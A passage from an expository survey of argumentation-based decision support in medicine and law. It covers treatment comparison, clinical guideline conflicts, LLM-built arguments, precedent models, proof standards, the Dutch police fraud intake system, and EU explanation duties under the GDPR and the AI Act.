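A treatment can be better than its rival on one outcome and worse on another. Meta-analysis, the standard statistical method for combining trials, pools the results for a single outcome. It does not settle whether a benefit on one outcome is worth a side effect on another. Hunter and Williams (2016), in *Aggregating Evidence about the Positive and Negative Effects of Treatments*, present a method for this, which they first published in 2012. It compares two treatments at a time:

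1. Each result that favours a treatment becomes an argument for it. So does every combination of results that favour the same treatment, because several small benefits may together outweigh a drawback that none of them outweighs alone.
2. Arguments for opposite treatments attack each other.
3. The user states preferences over outcomes, taking the size of each effect into account. An argument based on a less important benefit then loses its attack on an argument based on a more important one.
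4. Arguments about study quality, called meta-arguments, attack every argument that uses weak evidence, such as a flawed trial or a result that is not statistically significant.
5. The program accepts arguments as it would for the grounded extension.

One of their case studies uses evidence from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) on patients with raised pressure in the eye, which can lead to glaucoma. The table compares two kinds of medication, prostaglandin analogues and beta-blockers. Except in the first row, the figures show how many times as likely each outcome was with a prostaglandin analogue as with a beta-blocker.

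| Outcome | Result | Favours | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in eye pressure | 1.32 lower | prostaglandin | yes |
| Acceptable eye pressure | 1.54 | prostaglandin | yes |
| Breathing problems | 0.59 | prostaglandin | yes |
| Cardiovascular problems | 0.87 | prostaglandin | no |
| Allergy | 1.25 | beta-blocker | no |
| Red eyes | 3.59 | beta-blocker | yes |

The four results for the prostaglandin produce 15 arguments, and the two for the beta-blocker produce three. If the user adds the meta-argument about statistical significance, it defeats every argument that uses the cardiovascular or allergy result. This leaves seven arguments for the prostaglandin and one, about red eyes, for the beta-blocker. Without preferences, all eight are undecided. The prostaglandin wins if the user ranks lower eye pressure above avoiding red eyes, while the beta-blocker wins if a patient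 cares more about avoiding red eyes than about all three remaining benefits of the prostaglandin.

The meta-argument can also decide a comparison by itself. Sympathomimetics, another kind of eye medication, had two advantages over beta-blockers, neither statistically significant, so the meta-argument defeats every argument for sympathomimetics. Without it, a user who ranked protecting sight above avoiding allergies and drowsiness would get the opposite answer. The rule is severe because a result can miss the threshold for significance just because the trial was small, and especially severe for side effects, which most trials are not designed to measure. Hunter and Williams let users limit the rule to the outcome that a treatment is meant to improve.

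The researchers applied the method to three NICE guidelines, on glaucoma, high blood pressure and pre-eclampsia, with 56 results and 16 treatment options in all. The conclusions were consistent with NICE's recommendations, although these were sometimes more refined because NICE's panels also considered costs and clinical experience. This was a fairly easy test because NICE had already selected and pooled the trials, and the researchers chose the preferences themselves.

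The blood pressure table in the 2016 presentation appears to count six of its 25 results in favour of the wrong drug. For example, patients on calcium channel blockers had a 38% higher risk of heart failure than patients on thiazide diuretics, but the table counts this in favour of the calcium channel blockers. No semantics can detect such a mistake, but a reader can, because the table shows each result next to the drug it is supposed to favour.

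The method is more informative when there is no agreed answer to reproduce. In a review of lung cancer treatments, the researchers compared 27 regimens using more than 200 results and eight combinations of preferences and meta-arguments. They report that their analysis was finer-grained than an existing review by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. Repeating the analysis with each combination shows which conclusions hold under all of them and which depend on one clinician's values or standards of evidence.

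### Patients with several conditions

*Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation* (Čyras and Oliveira, 2019) extends assumption-based argumentation with preferences and goals for patients whose guidelines conflict. In its example, a diabetes guideline recommends an NSAID (an anti-inflammatory drug such as aspirin) to reduce blood clotting. But an osteoarthritis guideline advises against aspirin because it increases gastrointestinal bleeding, which the patient already has.

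The program starts by assuming that every recommendation applies, then uses the patient's conditions to find the conflicts. If one recommendation attacks another that the patient prefers, the preferred one attacks the first instead. In ASPIC+ the attack would fail, and the program could accept both recommendations. Reversing the attack keeps the conflict in the graph, so no extension contains both. Each extension is a possible treatment plan, and the program chooses the one that best meets the patient's goals, in the clinician's order of importance.

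Suppose aspirin is the only NSAID available. If the patient insists on medication, the program recommends aspirin. If the patient has no preference and the clinician ranks avoiding bleeding above reducing clotting, the program recommends against aspirin. The program applies the patient's preference before the clinician's priorities, so a patient who is bleeding can get a recommendation for a drug that makes bleeding worse. A hospital would need a safety rule that no preference could override.

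Čyras and Oliveira suggest that a different NSAID, such as ibuprofen, could resolve the conflict if available. But ibuprofen can also cause gastrointestinal bleeding. A program without that fact would show no conflict in the switch, so someone with clinical knowledge has to check for missing objections even in a small example.

*ROAD2H* (Domínguez, Prociuk and colleagues, 2023) connected an argumentation system for patients with several conditions to a commercial health record system in Serbia. Its main guideline was for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Lung specialists agreed with the program's assessment of symptom severity 97% of the time, and with one of its proposed care plans 98% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the program could propose several plans and the specialist had to agree with only one. The researchers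 concluded that the approach needs further tests with other guidelines and more combinations of diseases.

CONSULT, a British project, aims to help stroke survivors manage their health and avoid another stroke. It combines readings from wearable sensors with health records and guidelines, and patients can ask a chatbot for advice and explanations. In *Argumentation Schemes for Clinical Decision Support*, Sassoon, Kökciyan and colleagues (2021) worked with a general practitioner to develop argument schemes for choosing blood pressure drugs. A treatment that achieves the clinical goal gets an argument in its favour. The critical questions are whether the patient has a contraindication, has reacted badly to the drug, or has taken it before without benefit. Each "yes" produces a counterargument, so the doctor can see whether the program excluded a drug because of the patient's age or because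 of a past reaction.

The general practitioner who supplied the reasoning also checked the results on a set of case studies, so the check shows only that the schemes capture one doctor's approach. Sassoon and colleagues planned to compare the schemes with the decisions of a panel.

Balatsoukas, Kokciyan and colleagues tested CONSULT with six healthy volunteers from a London university (*In the wild pilot usability assessment of a connected health system*). After a day of training, the volunteers used the app for three days with the chatbot and three days without it. They liked having all their readings in one place, but had trouble interpreting them, especially the heart traces, and wanted the chatbot to talk more like their doctor. Logged use of the app did not differ with and without the chatbot. The pilot measured only usability, not whether the advice was sound or would help stroke patients.

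A larger study was to recruit stroke survivors for 17 days. According to CONSULT's *Participant Information sheet* (2023), the app would show them synthetic blood pressure and heart readings instead of their own. That is a sensible precaution for an unproven system, but it means even this study could not test advice based on patients' own readings. The project does not appear to have published the results.

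### Treatment advice for brain tumours

In all these systems, people had to enter the rules, schemes or trial results. ArgEval instead uses a language model to turn guidelines into arguments, and builds them before it sees any patient. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, tested it on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. It works as follows:

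1. A language model reads the guidelines and lists the treatments they mention. It found 179 in four guideline documents, and the researchers kept nine single treatments that at least three of the documents covered.
2. For each treatment, the model writes arguments for and against, with a base score for each and a condition for when it applies. For example, one argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or if the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of everyday functioning.
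3. When a patient arrives, the model extracts the relevant facts from a written description.
4. The program removes every argument whose condition the patient does not meet, along with any arguments below it, and calculates each treatment's strength with DF-QuAD.

The test used 360 invented patients, covering every combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test on the tumour, five levels of functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. Each patient had one label for each of nine treatments ("recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended"), giving 3,240 labels in total. Dejl and colleagues tried eight variants of ArgEval with each of two language models. The variants differed in whether arguments could have further arguments below them, whether the model also estimated a starting score for the treatment itself, and whether it followed an argument scheme for medical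 treatments.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model asked directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| New arguments for each patient, best of four variants | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| ArgEval, best of eight variants | 84.9% | 88.2% |
| ArgEval, average of eight variants | 67.4% | 78.8% |
| ArgEval, worst of eight variants | 44.3% | 62.8% |

The best ArgEval variant, out of 16 attempts, matched only 14 more labels than the better of the two models asked directly, and a hospital could not easily have picked it in advance. Adding the argument scheme raised one variant from 78.9% to 88.2% with Qwen but lowered it from 84.9% to 70.1% with gpt-oss. The variants that estimated a starting score for the treatment usually did much worse than those that started every treatment at 0.5.

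The scoring rule may explain part of that difference. "Recommended" matched any strength from 0.5 to 1, "not recommended" any from 0 to 0.5, and "maybe" any from 0.25 to 0.75. If the endpoints count, a strength of exactly 0.5 matches all three labels. A treatment that starts at 0.5 stays there when none of its arguments apply to the patient, and would therefore match whatever its label. A separate measure of how well each method ranked the treatments does not have this problem. On that measure, the best Qwen variant scored 0.977 out of 1, against 0.953 for Qwen asked directly.

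ArgEval has a clearer advantage in the amount of text it generates, because it builds the arguments once and reuses them. Over the whole test, each of its variants generated at most 2.3 million tokens (short pieces of text), while the two models asked directly each generated at least 5.4 million.

Reusing the arguments also means that a correction can carry over to later patients. In most of the systems described earlier, a user who corrects an argument changes one decision, and the same mistake can return with the next case. Dejl and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a gpt-oss variant that had matched 80.1% of labels. For one older patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, it ranked two unsuitable treatments, surgery and a long course of radiotherapy, above a suitable drug. They made two corrections:

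- **Radiotherapy:** they slightly raised the base scores of the arguments against the long course and lowered those of the arguments for it.
- **Surgery:** the program already had the right objections, but the model had not recognised that they applied to the thalamus. The researchers clarified the descriptions of two of the facts it had to extract.

These changes raised the match rate over all 360 patients to 87.8%, a gain of about 250 labels. Many of the invented patients shared the problems that the researchers had just fixed, because a third had tumours in the thalamus and half were 75 or older. Real patients vary more, so each correction would probably help fewer of them. A mistaken correction would also affect many patients, which is a reason to rerun old cases before accepting any change to the shared arguments.

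The labels came from rules that a cancer specialist had helped write and had reviewed, so a program that ran those rules would have matched every label for these patients and treatments. ArgEval would be more useful where nobody has written such rules, but the test did not measure how well it works there. No clinicians used the system, so it is also unknown whether they would find the right argument to correct.

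ArgMed-Agents also uses language models for clinical decisions and structures the discussion with argument schemes. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a step towards systems whose recommendations doctors can negotiate. For instance, a doctor might reply to a drug interaction warning that the patient's genetic profile reduces the risk. The paper presents this kind of exchange as a goal for future systems.

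### What has reached routine care

PROforma has the best-documented record of use. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* reported in 2013 that many PROforma applications were in routine use, including for NHS Direct, an English health advice service, and for meetings of hospital specialists. NHS Direct closed in 2014. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (Sutton, Taylor and Earle, 2006) describes another application, in which patients had their blood pressure measured at a pharmacy and a program sent recommendations to a professional who could change the prescription. Systems that compute extensions or argument strengths do not seem to have a comparable record. ROAD2H came closest because it was linked to a working health record system.

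Part of the explanation applies to all medical decision support. *Ethical issues in implementation research* summarises COGENT, a randomised trial of computerised guidelines for asthma and angina in general practices in the north of England. The system had no significant effect on prescribing, other care or patients' quality of life, and doctors rarely used it. According to a survey cited by Sassoon and colleagues, low adoption is partly due to advice that does not fit the individual patient, particularly one with several conditions, and to the difficulty of sharing knowledge between systems. Argumentation could help with the first problem, but it does not help connect a program to a hospital's records.

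Writing and updating the arguments also takes a lot of work. *Linked Argumentation Graphs for Multidisciplinary Decision Support* reports more than 65 decision points in the diagnosis and treatment of breast cancer alone, and a new trial can change the arguments at any of them. The work can go faster when the need is urgent. *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge* describes how an experienced PROforma modeller, advised by clinicians, began turning COVID-19 guidance from March 2020 into an online demonstration. Language models could reduce the work further, but the spread in results across ArgEval's variants suggests that experts would have to check the output. Developers also have to meet the rules on medical software.

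A hospital deciding whether to pay for these systems would want to know whether patients do better and how much time the systems take. The evaluations measured agreement with guidelines or specialists, ease of use, and matches with labels, but not patient outcomes. A standard consultation with a general practitioner in the UK lasts ten minutes, and patients, carers and clinicians told the CONSULT researchers that this was too short to make sense of the data and discuss the options. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether inspecting and correcting a program's arguments might take longer than working without the program, which can't be determined from the CONSULT pilot or the ArgEval test.

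## Legal decisions: conflicting rules, precedents and evidence

A judge has to decide between two parties who want opposite outcomes. The loser can appeal, so the judge has to answer the loser's arguments as well as set out the winner's. Rules, precedents and evidence also often conflict, because statutes have exceptions, courts decide similar cases differently, and witnesses disagree. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, argue that argumentation suits law because legal conclusions are defeasible, open to challenge and sensitive to values.

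### Cases as sets of factors

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, earlier decisions, called precedents, constrain later courts. HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley described in a 1990 book, generated arguments from precedents about trade secrets, which are confidential business information. CATO, from Vincent Aleven's 1997 thesis, taught law students to argue in the same way. CATO describes a case by its factors, typical facts that each favour one side. In HYPO, a fact could also favour a side more or less strongly, but most later research has used CATO's simpler factors, according to Bench-Capon.

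Four of these factors are enough for an example:

- **Materials** (favours the plaintiff): a former employee of the plaintiff brought product information to the defendant.
- **Knowledge** (favours the plaintiff): the defendant knew that the information was confidential.
- **Disclosure** (favours the defendant): the plaintiff had revealed the information to outsiders.
- **Reverse engineering** (favours the defendant): a competitor could work the information out from the product.

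*Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) codes a real precedent, the Yokana case, as materials, disclosure and reverse engineering, with a decision against the plaintiff. Suppose that in a second, invented precedent, Vale, the factors were materials, knowledge and reverse engineering, and the plaintiff won. A new case has all four factors. HYPO would set out the dispute in three steps:

1. The plaintiff cites Vale, which shares three factors with the new case.
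2. The defendant replies that the plaintiff in Vale had not disclosed anything, and cites Yokana as a counterexample.
3. The plaintiff replies that the defendant in Yokana did not know the information was confidential.

CATO also groups factors under broader issues, such as whether the information was secret. This lets a party play down a difference between cases. Here the plaintiff could say that reverse engineering also counted against secrecy in Vale, yet the plaintiff there still won. Bench-Capon argues in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint* that these broader issues should not determine which outcomes a precedent allows, but are invaluable for explaining the reasoning.

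### What a precedent requires

HYPO's three steps show each side's best points but not whether a precedent forces the result. To work that out, a designer can treat a precedent as a conflict that a court has already resolved, and write it as two defeasible rules and a priority. Suppose the court in Yokana gave disclosure as its reason:

- y1: materials ⇒ the plaintiff wins
- y2: disclosure ⇒ the defendant wins
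- y2 has priority over y1

The philosopher John Horty developed this idea into a theory of how precedents constrain courts, set out most fully in *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty, 2025). In his reason model, a reason is a set of factors that favour the same side, and adding factors to a reason never makes it weaker. When a court decides a case, it ranks its stated reason above every reason the loser had in that case. A later court may not reverse this ranking. In his result model, the stated reason does not matter, and a precedent binds only if the new facts are at least as strong for the side that won the earlier case.

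Suppose the court in Vale relied on the defendant's knowledge. Under the reason model, the judge in the new case has these options:

| Winner | Stated reason | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | materials | no, because Yokana ranks disclosure above materials |
| Plaintiff | knowledge, with or without materials | yes |
| Defendant | reverse engineering | no, because Vale ranks knowledge above reverse engineering |
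| Defendant | disclosure, with or without reverse engineering | yes |

Either side can win, but the judge cannot rely on two of the six possible grounds. The judge's choice adds to the ranking and constrains later courts. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues that courts are better understood as building such a shared ranking case by case than as making and amending rules.

### When the precedents contradict each other

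Suppose a third court heard a case, Marsh, with the same factors as Yokana, but found for the plaintiff because of the materials. Yokana implies that disclosure takes priority over materials, and Marsh implies the opposite. Under the original reason model, a decision is permissible only if the whole collection of cases stays consistent. This collection is already inconsistent, so no decision in any future case would be permissible.

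Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* studies a repair that Horty suggested, in which a court may not add a new contradiction to the ranking but need not remove the old ones. Canavotto proves that this rule always allows at least one decision, so the precedents can never require both outcomes at once.

Once Marsh is added, the plaintiff has to win the four-factor case. A decision for the defendant would rank disclosure, alone or with reverse engineering, above materials and knowledge together. That would create a new contradiction with Marsh, where materials alone were enough for the plaintiff to win. Yokana doesn't help the defendant, because the court there weighed disclosure against materials without knowledge. The judge can find for the plaintiff on the ground of knowledge without contradicting any of the three precedents.

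Checking the definition directly would mean comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons, about 67 million (2²⁶) pairs for 26 factors. Canavotto shows that a program needs to compare the proposed decision only with the existing cases. With 100 precedents, half for each side, it needs at most 150 comparisons.

Sometimes either side could win, but every possible decision contradicts some precedent. Canavotto then suggests preferring the decision that fewer precedents contradict, provided that at least as many support it. In her example, each way of deciding for the plaintiff contradicts one precedent, while deciding for the defendant contradicts two and has no more support. This method counts precedents from all courts equally, whereas lawyers give some courts more weight than others. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds the hierarchy of courts and the dates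 of decisions, and identifies conditions under which these settle a conflict. If a higher court had decided Yokana and its decision overrode Marsh, the judge in the four-factor case would again be free to decide either way.

Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, tested such methods on 201 real US decisions about whether police had grounds to prolong a traffic stop on suspicion of drug offences. Courts found suspicion in about 62% of the cases. There were 18 factors, such as nervous behaviour or inconsistent answers, and all of them favoured the police. The researchers split the cases 30 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and compared five methods:

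- **Strict:** answer only if all the applicable precedents agree.
- **Majority:** follow the side with more applicable precedents.
- **Reliability vote:** count votes as in the majority method, but make a precedent less likely to vote if courts often decided the other way in cases it applied to.
- **Weighted:** drop redundant precedents, and give more weight to those whose outcome matched those of other cases they applied to.
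- **Random forest:** a standard machine-learning method that does not cite precedents.

The score below averages a measure of accuracy over the two outcomes. Always answering "suspicion" would score about 0.38.

| Method | Cases answered | Score on those cases | Score if unanswered cases count as "suspicion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 68.7% | 0.841 | 0.733 |
| Majority | 82.9% | 0.786 | 0.751 |
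| Reliability vote | 85.9% | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| Weighted | 85.9% | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.740 | 0.740 |

The differences in the last column are small for test sets of about 40 cases, so the safest conclusion is that using precedents did not reduce accuracy here. On average, the weighted method cited 2.47 precedents per decision, few enough for a lawyer to read, while the reliability vote cited 6.14.

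Some of the contradictions came from the coding, not the courts. One factor, "vehicle contents suggest drugs", covered both a strong smell of marijuana and the presence of syringes. Judges had good reason to treat these differently, but in the coded data the cases had identical facts and opposite outcomes.

### The same arguments under different standards of proof

Courts also have to decide what happened, and how sure they must be depends on the kind of case. A claimant in a civil case usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Dung's semantics do not represent this difference. Carneades, a model that Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Douglas Walton published in 2007, assigns a proof standard to each disputed statement. In a 2009 version by Gordon and Walton, arguments have weights from 0 to 1, and three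 of the standards are:

- **Preponderance of the evidence:** the strongest argument for the statement outweighs the strongest one against it.
- **Clear and convincing evidence:** in addition, the strongest argument for it exceeds a threshold α, and its lead over the strongest argument against exceeds a second threshold β.
- **Beyond reasonable doubt:** in addition, the strongest argument against it is below a third threshold, γ.

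Suppose a company says that a former employee copied secret drawings. It sues for damages, and a prosecutor charges the employee with theft. A colleague saw the copying (0.8), and a computer log shows that someone used the employee's password (0.5). A friend says that the employee was elsewhere at the time (0.4). The weights in parentheses and the thresholds α = 0.6, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 are invented.

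| Standard | Added test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 0.8 > 0.4 | met |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 0.8 > 0.6 and 0.8 − 0.4 > 0.3 | met |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 0.4 < 0.2 | not met |

The company wins and the prosecution fails, although the arguments and weights are the same. A more confident eyewitness would not help the prosecutor, because the alibi would still weigh 0.4. The prosecutor has to weaken the alibi, for instance by showing that the friend was unsure of the date.

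The computer log makes no difference in this example because each standard compares only the strongest argument on each side. Ten independent witnesses would count no more than the strongest one, unless the designer combined their testimony into one argument with its own weight. The weights are as hard to justify as the base scores of a QBAF, and courts do not state their thresholds as numbers.

Carneades also represents the burden of proof, which determines who has to support a statement and who loses if the evidence falls short. A court has to give judgment even then, whereas a medical program can report "undecided" and wait for another test. If the best arguments on both sides each weighed 0.6, the company would lose, because it has the burden of proving the copying. Within one argument, the company has to support an ordinary premise if the employee challenges it, but an exception, such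 as the company having given permission to copy the drawings, counts only if the employee raises and supports it.

### Predicting decisions on human rights

ANGELIC organises a field of law as a hierarchy, with legal issues at the top and factors below them. Each node has a condition for accepting it, based on the nodes beneath. *ANGELIC Secrets*, by Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, describes how analysts build this hierarchy from precedents and other sources. Their version for US trade secrets also connects the factors to the underlying facts, because earlier systems gave each factor the same force in every case.

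In a 2023 study, Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon applied the method to Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Their tool matched the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights in 97% of test cases at the first attempt. In 2016, Aletras and colleagues had reached an average of 79% on three articles of the Convention, including Article 6, using machine learning on the text of judgments.

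The two figures measure performance on different tasks. The machine-learning system worked directly from text, whereas a person had to read each case and enter the answers that the ANGELIC tool needed. If that person has to judge whether a trial took an unreasonably long time, they do much of the legal work before the program starts. The 97% figure shows that the encoded law leads from the right answers to the right outcome, but not that two users would enter the same answers or that a user who does not know the outcome would enter the right ones.

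### Taking in fraud reports for the Dutch police

The Dutch police run one of the few argumentation systems in daily public use. When the project began, they received about 40,000 complaints a year about online fraud, such as fake web shops (Bex, Peters and Testerink). According to Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues (2018), the project needed explanations that make legal and common sense, such as "the buyer paid and the seller did not deliver", rather than explanations based on patterns in data.

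Daphne Odekerken, who worked on the system, describes it in a chapter of the collection by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues (2023), *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*. It has 43 defeasible rules, 30 facts that it can ask about and seven conclusions to settle. It works as follows:

1. The citizen describes what happened in their own words.
2. The program extracts basic facts from the text by looking for set patterns of words, and asks the citizen to confirm them.
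3. It builds ASPIC+ arguments and computes the grounded extension.
4. It checks whether any missing fact could still change one of the seven conclusions.
5. If so, it asks about a fact that could matter, in an order that experts have set. If not, it stops.

A conclusion is stable if no further answer could change it. Borg and Bex illustrate this with a simplified set of nine rules inspired by Dutch fraud law. Suppose someone paid for a tuba that never arrived. If the seller gave no contact details, the tuba will presumably not come and the case is probably fraud, so the program has no reason to ask whether the details were false. If the seller did give details, that question matters, because false details suggest fraud and genuine ones suggest a delay.

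Checking stability is coNP-complete even without strict rules or preferences, so Odekerken and colleagues developed a faster approximate method. It can fail to detect that a conclusion is stable, but it never classifies an unstable conclusion as stable. The citizen may therefore have to answer an unnecessary question, but the program will not stop asking too early.

Explaining the conclusion takes more work than computing it. When every possible fact and its denial are included, the nine simplified rules produce 10 preferred extensions with an argument for fraud and 25 with an argument against it. Borg and Bex reduce these to facts that are necessary or sufficient for the conclusion. For a finding of fraud, the only necessary fact is that the complainant paid. One sufficient set of facts is that the complainant paid, the seller did not deliver and the seller gave no contact details. Borg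 and Bex planned a study with citizens and police analysts to test such explanations.

Hundreds of people have used the intake system every day since its launch in September 2019. The Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud* (2025), an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, says that the system can show which legal rules led to a question and why it does not need to ask another. The system may advise the citizen to continue with the report or to take another step, such as contacting a legal help desk. The citizen can ignore this advice, and the police process every report regardless of what the system concludes. TNO, an independent research organisation, studied how easy the system is to understand and use, and the police followed its recommendations. The entry gives no figures for how often the advice is right or how much time the system saves.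 The system's long use shows that argumentation can work in a public service where a mistake does limited harm.

### The cost of encoding law, and what encoding leaves out

Even a small set of hand-written rules can contain a gap. Under one of the nine simplified fraud rules, a case is usually not fraud if the complainant paid and the product does not seem fake. The rule does not require that the product arrived. As a result, in some of the preferred extensions the program concludes that there was no fraud because the product seems genuine, even though the seller delivered nothing. The effort of finding such gaps is easiest to justify when many people bring similar cases under stable law. Forty-three rules are worth writing for tens of thousands of complaints a year, but the same effort would not be justified for an unusual contract dispute.

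The parties may also agree on the rule and the events but disagree about whether the events fit the legal term. For example, they may dispute whether a company that showed its design to two suppliers disclosed it to outsiders. Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint* that a court has to settle such questions before it can apply the precedents about factors. A program can represent this as another dispute, with arguments that the suppliers were outsiders and that they were business partners bound to secrecy, so the judge can see where the parties disagree. But someone still has to decide how many suppliers are too many, and a program that starts from a list of factors doesn't show that decision.

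Past cases can also carry bias into new ones. Prajescu and Confalonieri cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used an opaque algorithm to look for fraud. The algorithm was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities demanded repayment from innocent families. A system with explicit rules would at least have shown whether nationality was a reason for flagging someone.

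Bias that is harder to see would remain. In the traffic-stop cases, "nervous behaviour" depends on a police officer's impression. If officers apply the phrase more readily to some groups of drivers, a program that follows precedent will treat a biased description as a fact. A driver can challenge the description in their own case, but finding the pattern requires comparing how often officers use it for different groups.

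### Language models on legal reasoning

A language model can read a case file and draft a judgment without anyone encoding the law. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (2025), Li Zhang, Kevin Ashley and colleagues asked eight language models to write three-step arguments like HYPO's. The models avoided inventing factors more than 90% of the time, but often left out relevant ones. When the cases shared no factors, most of the models wrote an argument even though they were told to stop, whereas HYPO would have had no case to cite.

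*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, also from 2025 and by Zhang, Ashley and others, tested whether models could identify which differences between two cases matter. The models were good at listing differences. They scored 65% to 92% on tracing a factor through a hierarchy like CATO's, and 11% to 34% on combining the steps. Newer models may do much better, but a program that already has the factors and the hierarchy can compute the answer exactly.

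In other experiments, language models followed the law more closely than judges did. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges were swayed by sympathy rather than precedent. In a 2026 follow-up about which state's law applied to a road accident, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52% for federal judges. The gap may not be purely one of skill, because some judges may have deliberately departed from the rule when they found its result unfair.

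None of these experiments compared a language model with an argumentation program on the same court cases, but they suggest that more accurate prediction is not a good reason to choose argumentation for law. The advantage of argumentation is that the losing party can see which precedent or premise decided the case and have the result recomputed without it, which a judgment written by a language model does not guarantee.

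A language model could read the file and propose factors, each with the passage that supports it, and a program could then work out which decisions the precedents allow. In the four-factor case, the result would depend on whether the model was right that the defendant knew the information was confidential. The Dutch police system handles the risk of such errors by asking the citizen to confirm the facts it extracts. In a lawsuit, both parties would need the chance to dispute the extracted facts.

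## Whether a set of arguments meets the legal duty to explain

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made by or with software, such as a refused loan. US law treats some medical software more leniently if doctors can check the reasons for its advice. None of these laws mentions argumentation, so whether a set of arguments is enough depends on what each law requires.

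### Decisions without a human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the European Union since May 2018. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to tell people about automated decisions when it obtains their data, and Article 15 lets people ask later. In each case, the organisation has to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. People can also ask for their data and, if the organisation got it from somebody else, for its source.

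These duties are tied to Article 22, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. A decision still falls under Article 22 if human involvement isn't meaningful, for example if an employee approves every score without looking at the case. In December 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

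Explaining a decision does not make it lawful. Rijo links an 825 million euro fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22, and gives fraud software deactivating a driver as a typical example. If no person seriously considers the deactivation and no exception applies, it breaches Article 22 even if there is a complete record of the program's arguments.

### The AI Act and its postponed dates

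The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. Three of its articles concern explanation:

- **Article 13** covers what the provider tells the deployer. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, a page run by the European Commission, gives the text. The system has to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and its instructions must state its purpose, tested accuracy and known risks.
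- **Article 14** covers the overseer. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much.
- **Article 86** covers the person affected. If a deployer makes a significant decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output, that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

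Legislators postponed many of the high-risk duties in July 2026 because standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and some work for courts. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same dates.

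It is less clear when people can start using the right to an explanation in Article 86. The amending regulation does not postpone the article, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. But AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows that the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that no customer can use the right before then. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which already exists. The bank's reading seems stronger, since a system has to be high-risk as well as listed, but a court may have to settle the question. Prajescu and Confalonieri give a third date, 2 August 2027, which does not match the official text.

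Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a company puts a system on the market before the high-risk duties start, the Act applies to the system's operators only once its design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

The patient with the painful joint would probably have no right to an explanation under either law. Software that advises on drugs usually counts as a medical device, so it falls outside Annex III. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply if the doctor really decides. The doctor may have a duty under national medical law to explain their reasons for the treatment, but that duty does not cover the program's reasons.

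Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion that this may limit the article's practical effect. Article 86 mainly adds coverage of decisions that a person makes with a system's help, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions often miss. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations have to enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which would be a higher standard than telling them which system the company used.

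### What counts as a meaningful explanation

The leading judgment on the GDPR duty to explain concerns a phone contract for ten euros a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the administrative court in Vienna thought the customer should receive, among other things, the data behind each factor and the mathematical formula for the score. The Vienna court asked the EU court what the law required.

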